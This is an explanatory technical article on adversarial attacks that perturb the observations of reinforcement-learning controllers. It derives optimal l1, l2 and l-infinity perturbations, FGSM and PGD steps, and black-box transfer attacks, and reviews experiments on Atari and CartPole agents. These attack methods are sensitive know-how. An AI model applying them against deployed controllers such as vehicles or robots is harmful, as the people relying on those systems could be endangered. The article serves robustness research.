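# Adversarial attacks on learned controllers with norm-bounded observation perturbations

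## What does it mean to attack a controller through its observations?

A learned controller is a neural network that repeatedly takes in a vector of numbers describing the current situation and outputs an action. Researchers have trained such networks to play video games, steer simulated robots and drive real cars. An observation attack alters only the numbers that enter the network, leaving the network's weights, the motors and the road unchanged. The controller then acts on a description of the world that is slightly wrong in a way an adversary has chosen.

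"Norm-bounded" means that the attacker may add any vector to the observation as long as the vector's size is at most a fixed number. Size is usually measured with the l1, l2 or l-infinity norm, and the choice affects both what an attacker can do and what a defender can prove.

### The control loop

At each discrete time step $t$, the world is in a true state $s_t$, which sensors or a screen turn into an observation $o_t$. The controller maps $o_t$ to an action $a_t$, and the world moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ that depends on $s_t$, $a_t$, and sometimes chance. Each step also yields a reward $r_t$, a number that measures how well the task is going. Most of these controllers are trained by reinforcement learning, a family of methods that adjust the network's weights by trial and error to increase the total reward.

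The mapping from observations to actions is the policy, written $\pi$. A deterministic policy gives one action for each observation. A stochastic policy gives a probability for every available action, and the controller draws one of them. A single run from start to finish is an episode, and the reward collected over it is the return:

$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward now. At $\gamma = 1$, the return is the plain sum of rewards. Experimenters often train with a discount and then report the undiscounted sum.

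Two standard tasks illustrate this. In the first, the controller must keep a pole upright while it is hinged to a cart that slides along a track. In the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, a common software version of the task, each observation is four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The controller can push the cart left or right with a fixed force. Every step earns a reward of 1, so the undiscounted return is the length of the episode. The episode ends when the pole tips past 12 degrees (about 0.21 radians), the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed.

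The other task is an Atari game. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to play seven Atari 2600 games from the picture on the screen. Their software turns each colour frame grey, shrinks and crops it to 84 by 84 pixels, and stacks the last four frames so that movement is visible in the input. Each observation therefore has 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 values. The reward is the change in the game score. The network estimates the return that would follow each legal action, and the controller takes the action with the highest estimate. Networks of this design are called deep Q-networks, or DQNs.

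The tasks differ not only in the number of inputs but also in whether the controller observes the true state. The cart's four readings are its complete state, so the observation and the true state are the same unless an attacker changes the observation. The Atari player only receives images of the game, whose true state is stored in the emulator's memory.

### What the attacker changes

Picture the attacker on the wire between sensor and network. At each step the attacker picks a perturbation $\delta_t$, and the loop becomes

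$$\tilde{o}_t = o_t + \delta_t, \qquad a_t = \pi(\tilde{o}_t), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t), \qquad \|\delta_t\| \le \epsilon,$$

where $P$ stands for the rule by which the world moves and $\epsilon$ for the size limit. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, write the model in almost these symbols. The detail that matters is in the third expression: the next state follows from the true state $s_t$, and the false observation enters only through the action.

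Suppose the pole leans 0.02 radians to the right and the other three readings are zero. A competent controller pushes right, to bring the cart back under the pole. If the attacker subtracts 0.04 from the angle, the network receives −0.02 and the controller pushes left. The real lean is still +0.02, so this push makes it worse. At the next step the attacker gets a new true observation and can alter that one too. If the controller had still pushed right after receiving the altered reading, the attack would have achieved nothing at that step, however much it changed the network's internal activations.

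Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave this setting its usual formal name, the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP), and defined the perturbation set $B(s)$ as every observation the attacker may present when the true state is $s$. In practice, $B(s)$ is nearly always a norm ball around the true observation, often clipped to the range of possible values, such as valid pixel intensities. The attacks in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) include such a clipping step.

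The attacker usually wants a low return. Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, put this as a minimisation over the whole sequence of perturbations:

$$\min_{\delta_0, \delta_1, \dots} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta_t\| \le \epsilon \ \text{ for all } t.$$

An attacker can also try to steer an agent towards a state chosen in advance, as Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) did with game-playing agents in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Fan and colleagues study attacks meant to cause safety violations, which can increase while the task reward holds steady. They report violations per step as well as per episode, because an attack that ends the episode early leaves fewer steps on which to count violations.

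Several related attacks do not alter the controller's observations directly. An attack on the dynamics changes how the world responds, for instance by making the pole heavier, but the controller still receives correct observations. An attack on the actions replaces the controller's command before it takes effect. A poisoning attack corrupts rewards or other learning signals during training so that the finished controller is faulty. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) lists many variants. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) studies a hostile opponent, another player in the same environment that can influence the controller's observations only through its own moves.

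### Measuring a perturbation

For a perturbation with $d$ coordinates, the three norms are

$$\|\delta\|_1 = \sum_{i=1}^{d} |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{d} \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

Suppose an attacker shifts the cart's position reading by 0.03 and the pole's angle reading by −0.04, so that $\delta = (0.03,\, 0,\, -0.04,\, 0)$. The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, 0.07. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length, 0.05. The l-infinity norm is the largest absolute change, 0.04. If the limit is 0.05, this perturbation is allowed under l-infinity, exactly at the limit under l2, and not allowed under l1.

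The ball of radius $\epsilon$ is the set of all perturbations whose norm is at most $\epsilon$. In two dimensions, the l-infinity ball is a square with sides parallel to the axes, and at each corner both coordinates change by the full $\epsilon$. The l2 ball is a disc. The l1 ball is a diamond with its corners on the axes, where one coordinate changes by $\epsilon$ and the other doesn't change. For the same $\epsilon$, the diamond fits inside the disc and the disc fits inside the square.

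These shapes differ more in higher dimensions. For the cart's four readings, the l1 ball has 8 corners and the l-infinity ball has 16. For the Atari player, the counts are 56,448 and $2^{28{,}224}$. An l-infinity attacker on the Atari frames can change every pixel at once by up to $\epsilon$, because changing one pixel doesn't reduce how much it can change the others.

A norm also does not account for units. An l-infinity limit of 0.05 on the cart allows an angle error of almost a quarter of the failure angle, but a position error of only about 2% of the distance to the end of the permitted track. Fan and colleagues apply their limit to raw sensor values, so they have to choose it separately for each environment. Their limits range from 0.05 to 0.20 on three simulated vehicle tasks and from 0.003 to 0.007 in a driving simulator.

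### Budget and access

The limit $\epsilon$ is the attacker's budget. It is usually a per-step budget, which applies to each observation separately, so a 500-step episode with the cart allows 500 perturbations of size up to $\epsilon$. An episode budget limits the whole sequence. Lin and colleagues cap the number of steps the attacker may perturb. A switch $b_t$, either 0 or 1, turns the perturbation on or off at step $t$, and the switches may add up to at most $\Gamma$, which is far below the episode's length. The attacker must then choose when to perturb as well as how. Without the cap, an episode of $L$ steps has $2^L$ possible on-off patterns. One could also cap the combined size of all the perturbations and let the attacker distribute it across steps.

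The budget limits how much an attacker may change the observations, but attackers also differ in their access to the controller. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the controller's parameters and can compute gradients, which show which way to move each input value and how much the output will respond. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the parameters. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) considers black-box attackers who train their own controller on the same task, compute perturbations against it, and rely on these to work on the target as well.

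"Black-box" means that the attacker can't see inside the network, but it covers a wide range of access. Some attackers can query the target, feeding it inputs and recording its actions, while others can't but have recordings of good behaviour. Fan and colleagues give their attacker 20 recorded episodes per target and a matching environment to practise in, but it can't query the network or see its parameters. Like the attacker in every other version of the threat model, it still reads the true observation at every step and delivers the altered one.

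### Where the model came from, and why there is a limit at all

The idea began with image classifiers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to an image, measured in l2, that would make a network assign it a chosen wrong label. They found such changes for every network they studied, mostly too small to see, and called the altered images adversarial examples. Random noise was far less harmful. On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but 51% were still classified correctly, while perturbations of about 0.06 computed against the network reduced accuracy to zero. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) then used the l-infinity norm and introduced the fast gradient sign method, a one-step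 attack that needs little computation.

Attacks on controllers followed in early 2017. In *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, Behzadan and Munir (2017) altered the frames that a DQN received while it was still learning to play Pong, so theirs was largely a training-time attack. A month later, Huang and colleagues attacked controllers that were already trained, under all three norms. Work from 2026 still uses essentially the same set-up.

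One reason to limit the size of perturbations is concealment. Behzadan and Munir capped theirs to avoid detection, and Lin and colleagues argued that an attacker who strikes rarely is also harder to catch. Goodfellow and colleagues argued more precisely that a classifier has no good reason to respond to changes smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, because an 8-bit image discards them. This argument applies well to Atari frames but less well to the cart, where nobody is looking at the four readings and "hard to notice" would have to mean hard for a software check to detect.

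Sensor error gives a different justification, which does not require a real attacker. Zhang and colleagues use the example of a car that plans its route from a GPS position. The position is always somewhat off, and a planner that ignores this may drive into a wall. In this case, the norm ball represents the errors that the sensor might make, and the adversary represents the worst of them. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) calls the l-infinity ball "the standard model for small bounded sensor errors", although its observations are grids of zeros and ones, and the simulator never produces the fractional values that a small perturbation would create. Researchers disagree about how well norm balls describe real sensors.

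Without any limit, the problem becomes trivial, as Zhang and colleagues point out. An attacker could show the Atari player the same blank frame at every step. No network could then play better than it would without seeing the game, so we would learn nothing about the network. A limit can also be too loose for some situations. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi et al., 2026) describes a controller that has to cross a narrow bridge. On open ground, an attacker can remove nearly all the information in the observation and the controller will still recover. If the attacker does the same on the bridge, and there is no other way across, no amount of training will help.

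## How does the choice of norm change an attack on one observation?

At a single time step, a white-box attacker reads the true observation $o$ and chooses one perturbation $\delta$ with norm at most $\epsilon$. Suppose the controller scores two actions and takes the one with the higher score. Let $g$ be the wrong action's score minus the right action's score. When the controller acts correctly, $g$ is negative, and the attacker succeeds at this step by pushing it above zero.

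For a neural network, $g$ is a complicated function of the observation, but it is often close to linear over small distances. The best attack on a linear function has an exact formula.

### The best attack on a linear output

If $g$ is linear, adding $\delta$ to the observation changes it by

$$w \cdot \delta = \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i \delta_i,$$

where $w$ is the gradient. Its entry $w_i$ is the amount by which $g$ rises when input $i$ rises by one unit. The attacker wants this sum to be as large as the norm ball allows.

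Under the l-infinity norm, the attacker can change each input by up to $\epsilon$ independently of the others. The attacker raises an input by $\epsilon$ if its gradient entry $w_i$ is positive and lowers it by $\epsilon$ if $w_i$ is negative. Each input contributes $\epsilon |w_i|$, for a total of $\epsilon \|w\|_1$.

Under the l2 norm, moving one input leaves less room to move the others. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $w \cdot \delta \le \|w\|_2 \|\delta\|_2$, with equality only when $\delta$ points in the same direction as $w$. The attacker therefore moves along the gradient, $\delta = \epsilon w / \|w\|_2$, and gains $\epsilon \|w\|_2$.

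Under the l1 norm, a unit of change costs the same on every input, so the attacker spends the whole budget where it has the most effect:

$$\sum_i w_i \delta_i \;\le\; \max_i |w_i| \, \sum_i |\delta_i| \;\le\; \epsilon \|w\|_\infty.$$

Putting all of $\epsilon$ on the input with the largest gradient entry, in the direction of its sign, reaches this bound.

Each of these gains is the budget times a norm of the gradient, but not the norm that limits the perturbation. It is the dual norm, which mathematicians define as the most that a linear function can gain within a ball of radius 1:

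$$\|w\|_* = \max_{\|\delta\| \le 1} w \cdot \delta.$$

The dual of the lp norm is the lq norm with $1/p + 1/q = 1$, so the l1 and l-infinity norms are dual to each other and the l2 norm is its own dual. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) states that, to a first approximation, an attack of size $\epsilon$ raises a network's loss by $\epsilon$ times the dual norm of the loss gradient. A defender can use this result by building a controller whose gradient has a small dual norm everywhere, as *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (Nie, Ji and colleagues, 2024) does for l-infinity attacks.

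Now suppose that a controller has four inputs and the gradient of $g$ is $(3, 4, 0, 12)$. Its l1 norm is 19, its l2 norm is $\sqrt{9 + 16 + 144} = 13$, and its l-infinity norm is 12. With a budget of 0.1, the attacks are:

- l-infinity: $\delta = (0.1,\, 0.1,\, 0,\, 0.1)$, which raises $g$ by 1.9;
- l2: $\delta \approx (0.023,\, 0.031,\, 0,\, 0.092)$, which raises it by 1.3;
- l1: $\delta = (0,\, 0,\, 0,\, 0.1)$, which raises it by 1.2.

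The third input has no influence on $g$, so the l-infinity attacker may as well leave it alone.

There are other norms in between. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) has one formula for all of them from l2 to l-infinity. For a linear function it reads

$$\delta_i = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(w_i) \left( \frac{|w_i|}{\|w\|_q} \right)^{q-1}.$$

At $q = 2$ this is the l2 attack, and as $q$ approaches 1 the exponent goes to 0, leaving only the sign. Under the sign rule, the perturbation to an input jumps from $-\epsilon$ to $+\epsilon$ when its gradient entry passes from slightly negative to slightly positive. For any $q$ above 1, an input with a small gradient entry moves only a little.

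The best attack also depends on the units of the inputs. If someone records the fourth input in millimetres instead of centimetres, its numbers become ten times larger and its gradient entry falls from 12 to 1.2. The l1 attacker then switches to the second input, although the controller behaves as before.

These formulas also show why random noise does much less harm than an attack of the same size. If a separate coin toss decides whether each input moves up or down by $\epsilon$, the contributions partly cancel, and the change in $g$ averages zero with a standard deviation of $\epsilon \|w\|_2$. In the four-input example that is 1.3, not far below the attacker's 1.9. But if all 28,224 inputs of the Atari player had equal influence, the l-infinity attacker's change would be 168 times the standard deviation of the noise. This is the main reason why small perturbations do so much harm in high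 dimensions. Goodfellow and colleagues expected the harm to grow in proportion to the number of inputs. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected this to the square root of that number, at least for newly initialised networks, because initial weights are usually set smaller when there are more inputs.

### One step on a real network

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) applies the l-infinity solution to a network. The attacker chooses a loss $J$ to increase, computes its gradient with respect to the observation, and moves every input by $\epsilon$ according to the sign of its gradient entry. This takes one backward pass through the network. Huang and colleagues used the method on game-playing controllers along with its l2 and l1 counterparts:

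$$\delta = \epsilon\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla J) \quad (\text{l-infinity}), \qquad \delta = \epsilon\, \frac{\nabla J}{\|\nabla J\|_2} \quad (\text{l2}).$$

The l1 version of the attack ranks the inputs by the size of their gradient entries and, starting with the largest, changes each as far as possible until the perturbation budget runs out.

Perturbations bounded in different norms look different on the screen. Huang and colleagues show an l-infinity perturbation of a Pong frame so faint that it vanishes when the frame is stored as an 8-bit image. Their l1 perturbation draws a fake ball below the real one. Both made a DQN miss the ball. To beat their more robust Pong controllers, Barbara and colleagues needed l2 perturbations that seemed to shift the opponent's paddle and hide the puck. Their l-infinity perturbations had no clear structure.

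An attack on an image classifier can use the training loss, because each image has a correct label. Games don't come with a label for the correct action at each step, so Huang and colleagues assumed that a well-trained controller's preferred action is the right one, and used a loss that rises as the controller gives that action less probability. This loss doesn't work directly on a DQN, because a tiny change in the input almost never changes the DQN's action, which makes the gradient zero nearly everywhere. To compute the attack, they converted the DQN's scores into probabilities with the softmax function, but left the controller unchanged.

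Robots usually need continuous actions, such as the torque at a joint. An attacker can try to move such an action as far as possible from its original value, which is the objective in Barbara and colleagues' Pong experiments and in the "maximal action difference" attack that *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses as a baseline. A one-step attack can't follow the gradient of the squared distance from the true observation, because the distance is at its minimum of zero there and the gradient is zero too. For a simulated running robot, Schott and colleagues instead pick a random target action within 0.00005 of the original and take an l2 step towards it. This small offset is enough because they rescale the gradient to a fixed length, so they only need its direction. These objectives cover only the current step, while stronger attacks also account for what happens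 afterwards.

FGSM relies on a linear approximation, and it is exact for logistic regression because the score is linear. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, and FGSM at $\epsilon = 0.25$ raised this to 99%. Huang and colleagues thought FGSM also works on deep networks because these often learn functions made of surprisingly large linear pieces. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that idea by tracing where the pieces begin and end. An image and its FGSM version lay on different pieces, and the path between them crossed more boundaries than a path in a random direction.

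That is a problem for the explanation, but less of one for the attack. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the damage predicted from the gradient closely matched the damage that attacks did to image classifiers. Both results can hold if the slope changes only a little from one piece to the next. I expect the one-step formulas to usually find a good perturbation, but not the best one.

### Many smaller steps

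Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used it both to attack networks and to train them. Despite the name, an attacker uses it to climb the loss:

$$\delta^{(k+1)} = \Pi\Big(\delta^{(k)} + \alpha\, v\big(\nabla J(o + \delta^{(k)})\big)\Big).$$

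Here $v$ is the best linear attack with a budget of 1, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ is the projection, which replaces a perturbation outside the ball with the nearest one inside it. The projection uses Euclidean distance, whichever norm defines the ball.

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019) gives the step and the projection for each norm. For l-infinity, the step follows the sign of the gradient, and the projection clips each entry of $\delta$ to between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. For l2, the step follows the gradient, and the projection scales $\delta$ down to length $\epsilon$ if it is longer.

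The l1 step changes only the most sensitive input. The projection is slightly more complicated. It subtracts the same amount $\lambda$ from the size of every entry and sets an entry to zero if its size is smaller than $\lambda$. The attacker chooses $\lambda$ so that the remaining sizes add up to $\epsilon$. For example, take $\delta = (0.3,\, -0.2,\, 0.02,\, 0)$ and a budget of 0.4. The sizes add up to 0.52, and $\lambda = 0.05$ gives $(0.25,\, -0.15,\, 0,\, 0)$, whose sizes add up to 0.4. The small third entry is now zero, so the projection also tends to produce perturbations that change few inputs.

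On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, Maini and colleagues used budgets of 0.03 for l-infinity, 0.5 for l2 and 12 for l1. The step sizes were 0.003, 0.05 and 1, each roughly a tenth of the budget. They ran 100 steps when testing against l-infinity and l1 attacks, and 500 against l2.

PGD can stop at a local optimum, so attackers usually run it several times from random starting points. Mądry and colleagues did this 100,000 times for each of several images, within an l-infinity ball. The runs ended at clearly different perturbations, but their losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better.

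The l1 case has been harder. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) points out that changing one input per step is very slow when there are thousands of inputs. Its attack, SLIDE, divides each step equally among all inputs whose gradient entries are above a chosen percentile. Maini and colleagues instead draw a random number between 5 and 20 at each step and change that many of the most sensitive inputs.

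Gradients can also mislead an l1 or l2 attacker. Tramèr and Boneh found that the first layer of a digit classifier trained against l-infinity attacks ignored any pixel darker than a threshold. An l1 attacker has enough budget to push a black pixel far past the threshold, but the gradient at a black pixel is zero, so PGD leaves it unchanged. The classifier therefore looked robust to l1 and l2 attacks by PGD, but attacks that don't use gradients broke it.

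Some attackers avoid projections by using the Frank–Wolfe method, which computes the best linear attack for the full budget and moves the current perturbation part of the way towards it. Both points lie in the ball, which is convex, so the new perturbation does too. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) recommends the method for l1, l2 and l-infinity because the linear problem has a closed-form solution in all three cases.

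### Why an l1 attack has to spread

The rule "put everything on the most sensitive input" works only if that input can change by the full budget. Pixel values are limited to the range from 0 to 1, so a pixel at 0.75 can rise by only 0.25, and a white pixel cannot be brightened at all.

In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) worked out the best linear attack with such limits. The attacker ranks the inputs by the size of their gradient entries, from largest to smallest, and pushes each in turn to the end of its range until the budget runs out. No other plan does better, because moving budget from a less sensitive input to a more sensitive one that still has room would increase the gain. Huang and colleagues' l1 attack on Atari frames already followed this rule.

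The gradient is again $(3, 4, 0, 12)$, this time with an l1 budget of 0.4. If the inputs have no limits, the attacker adds 0.4 to the fourth input and gains 4.8. If the fourth input is at 0.75 and its maximum is 1, it can rise by only 0.25. The attacker then adds the other 0.15 to the second input, if that input has room, and the total gain is $0.25 \times 12 + 0.15 \times 4 = 3.6$.

Input limits matter most for l1 because l1 budgets are usually much larger than the range of one input. With a budget of 12 and inputs from 0 to 1, the attacker must change at least 12 inputs to use the whole budget. An input with a random value has room for a change of 0.5 on average, which suggests about 24 inputs, and Croce and Hein calculate that the expected number is slightly higher. That is still under 1% of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. An l-infinity attacker who moves each input by 8/255 reaches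 the end of an input's range only if the input started near it.

Earlier l1 attacks projected onto the l1 ball and then clipped each input to its valid range, which can leave part of the budget unused. In the example, this would cut the fourth input's change from 0.4 to 0.25 and leave 0.15 of the budget unused, for a gain of 3.0 instead of 3.6. Croce and Hein showed that projecting exactly onto the set of perturbations that satisfy both limits takes essentially no more computation, and that it made almost every l1 attack they tried stronger. The problem doesn't arise with l-infinity, because both limits apply to each input separately and clipping twice gives the exact projection.

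An l1 attack can work without large changes to a few inputs. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) kept the l1 budget fixed and also capped the change to each input, combining an l1 limit with an l-infinity limit. Across 18 combinations of attack, data set and ordinarily trained image classifier, caps of 32/255 or lower preserved a median of 97% of the attacks' success, while the largest change to any input fell by a median of 80%. The cap has to be applied during the search, because clipping a finished perturbation reduced success by up to 88 percentage points. Results varied more for classifiers trained to resist attacks, so no single cap suits every network.

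An ℓ1 limit permits a concentrated perturbation without forcing the attacker to use one. In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) found that perturbations were most concentrated at around $p = 1.3$ rather than at $p = 1$. They attribute this mainly to a change of algorithm at $p = 1$.

When a controller's sensor readings are unbounded, as with a velocity, the attacker may not have to keep them within a range. The plain l1 solution then still applies, and the attacker can put the whole perturbation on one sensor.

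### Fixing the radii

At a radius of 0.1, the l-infinity attack on $(3, 4, 0, 12)$ was the strongest and the l1 attack the weakest. But a radius of 0.1 means something different in each norm. Moving all four inputs by 0.1 gives a perturbation with an l-infinity norm of 0.1, an l2 norm of 0.2 and an l1 norm of 0.4. If each attacker gets the budget that this perturbation would need, the order reverses (again without input limits):

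| Norm | Gain at radius 0.1 | Radius matched to dimension | Gain at matched radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 1.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| l2 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 2.6 |
| l1 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 4.8 |

If $g$ starts at −1.5, only the l-infinity attacker can change the action at equal radii, but all three attackers can at matched radii. If $g$ starts at −3, none of them can change it at equal radii, and only the l1 attacker can at matched radii.

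This isn't a quirk of one gradient. At equal radii, the three balls fit inside one another in any number of dimensions, as the diamond, disc and square do in two. For any perturbation,

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \|\delta\|_1.$$

The left inequality holds because the square of the largest entry is one of the terms in the sum of squares. For the right one, square the sum $\sum_i |\delta_i|$. The result contains every $\delta_i^2$ plus products that are never negative, so it is at least $\|\delta\|_2^2$. A perturbation with l1 norm at most $\epsilon$ therefore has l2 norm at most $\epsilon$, and one with l2 norm at most $\epsilon$ has l-infinity norm at most $\epsilon$. Writing $B_p(\epsilon)$ for the lp ball of radius $\epsilon$,

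$$B_1(\epsilon) \subseteq B_2(\epsilon) \subseteq B_\infty(\epsilon).$$

In the other direction, if no entry is larger than $\epsilon$, the $d$ squares add up to at most $d\epsilon^2$, so the l2 norm is at most $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$. And the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, applied to the sizes of the entries and a vector of ones, gives $\|\delta\|_1 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_2$. An l2 norm of at most $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$ thus implies an l1 norm of at most $\epsilon d$, and

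$$B_\infty(\epsilon) \subseteq B_2(\epsilon\sqrt{d}) \subseteq B_1(\epsilon d).$$

An l2 ball needs a radius of at least $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$ to contain the l-infinity ball of radius $\epsilon$, and an l1 ball needs at least $\epsilon d$, because the corners of the l-infinity ball have exactly those norms. These radii are 2 and 4 times $\epsilon$ for the cart's four readings, and 168 and 28,224 times $\epsilon$ for the Atari player's 28,224 inputs.

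Neither proof uses the gradient, so the containments apply to any controller, linear or not. When one set of perturbations contains another, the best attack in the larger set is at least as strong as the best attack in the smaller one, although a real algorithm may do worse in the larger set if it fails to find that attack. Which norm gives the stronger attacker therefore depends on the radii. The l-infinity attacker is always at least as strong as the other two when the radii are equal, and the l1 attacker is when the radii are matched to dimension.

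How much the attacks differ depends on the gradient. The three linear attacks are equally strong at equal radii if the gradient has only one non-zero entry, and at matched radii if all its entries have the same magnitude.

Huang and colleagues set the radius for each norm according to the input dimension, which favours l1 in their comparison. At $\epsilon = 0.001$, their l1 attacker has a budget of about 28, enough to turn 28 of the 28,224 inputs from black to white. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues recommend the same scaling because it keeps the typical change per pixel constant across norms. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) uses it to pair an l-infinity budget of 3/255 with an l2 budget on images of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours. The scaling gives an l2 budget of about 4.6, and the experiments used 5.

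Duhme and colleagues instead chose the radius for each norm that cut a classifier's accuracy to a third of its normal value. This is sensible for comparing what the perturbations look like, but it can't show which norm does more damage, since the radii were chosen to make every attack equally damaging.

Maini and colleagues used the usual CIFAR-10 radii of 0.03 for l-infinity, 0.5 for l2 and 12 for l1. At these radii, none of the three balls contains another. Changing all 3,072 inputs by 0.03 gives an l2 norm of about 1.7 and an l1 norm of about 92, both far above the corresponding radii. If every gradient entry equalled 1, the linear gains would be about 92 for l-infinity, 28 for l2 and 12 for l1. With a single entry of 1 and the rest zero, they would fall to 0.03 for l-infinity, 0.5 for l2 and at most 1 for l1, since a pixel value can't change by more than its full range.

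## Which norm did the most damage in experiments?

In the first experiment that tested all three norms on trained controllers, l1 attacks did the most damage. But Huang and colleagues, who ran it, set budgets that favour l1, and few later studies have tried several norms on the same controller. Most of the later evidence addresses the narrower question of whether an attacker does more harm by changing a few inputs a lot or all of them a little.

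### Three norms on four Atari games

Huang and colleagues attacked controllers for Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained some as DQNs and the others with trust region policy optimization (TRPO) or asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C), which adjust action probabilities directly. For each game and algorithm, they trained five controllers from different random starting weights and attacked up to three of those that scored within 80% of the maximum. Some combinations, such as Seaquest with A3C, had only one such controller. They perturbed the observations with a one-step attack, and each reported score is the average undiscounted return over ten episodes.

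At the same perturbation budget $\epsilon$, l1 attacks lowered scores the most, and the paper suggests them for attackers who don't need their changes to be invisible. An l-infinity attack with $\epsilon = 0.001$, on pixel values from 0 to 1, often cut the score by half or more. DQNs were more vulnerable than the other controllers, especially to l-infinity attacks on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

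However, part of this result follows from the matched radii, which make the l1 ball contain the other two. At $\epsilon = 0.001$, the l2 radius is 0.168 and the l1 radius is about 28. If all three radii had been 0.001, the l1 attacker could have changed a single pixel value by only a quarter of a gray level, and would almost certainly have done the least damage.

The design doesn't fully determine the result. A one-step attack only approximates the best one, and the approximation is riskier for l1. The l1 attack uses the gradient measured at a black pixel to change that pixel all the way to white, a thousand times further than the l-infinity attack moves it. The network's response could easily have flattened or reversed over that distance. A higher loss at each step also doesn't guarantee a lower final score. The experiment shows that large changes to a few pixels work on these controllers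 even when a single gradient guides them, but not that an l1 attacker is stronger in general.

At these radii, the l1 and l-infinity attackers both make a total change of about 28. The l-infinity attacker spreads it evenly over all inputs, so its gain under the linear formulas is 28 times their average gradient size. The l1 attacker concentrates it on the most sensitive inputs, so its gain is 28 times the average over those inputs. The l1 advantage is the ratio of the second average to the first, which is large if a few pixels, such as those near the ball in Pong, matter much more than the rest of the screen.

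The l-infinity result also depends on where in the system the attacker changes the input. A change of 0.001 is less than half an 8-bit gray level, so rounding erases it, and the attack can work only if the attacker alters the numbers after the last such rounding and before they reach the network. An attacker who tampers with an 8-bit video signal needs changes of at least about 0.002. The l1 attack survives rounding because it changes pixels by up to 255 levels. Part of the l2 attack can survive too, but at a radius of 0.168, at most about a quarter of the inputs can change by half a level or more.

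Another difficulty is that Atari controllers can be fragile even without an adversary. In *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019) added small uniform random noise to the frames of DQNs and of controllers trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), and the noise alone lowered scores considerably. They attribute this to the training data, since Atari frames never contain the noise or changes of lighting found in photographs. Huang and colleagues reported no such control, so the gradient may not account for all the damage they measured. A suitable control for their l1 attack would have been to turn 28 randomly chosen values black or white.

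Inkawhich and colleagues trained controllers with random noise and attacked them with l-infinity and l2 perturbations at five budgets each. Both kinds of perturbation lowered scores, but the results don't show which norm does more damage, because the researchers set the radii separately and aimed to compare ways of attacking a controller without access to it. In their Pong illustration, the l-infinity radius is 0.03 and the l2 radius is 2.4. Scaling the l-infinity radius by the square root of the input dimension would have given an l2 radius of about 5.0.

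### Perturbations computed on another network

Huang and colleagues tested two versions of their black-box attack, which computes perturbations on another controller. In the easier version, the attacker trains that controller for the same game with the same algorithm, but from different starting weights. In the harder version, the attacker doesn't know the algorithm either and uses a controller trained with a different one. Attacks generally weakened as the attacker knew less, but they still caused large drops in score in most games, even when the algorithms differed.

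The l1 attacks transferred best. For most combinations of game and algorithm, l1 perturbations computed on a controller trained with a different algorithm did nearly as much damage as those computed on the target controller itself.

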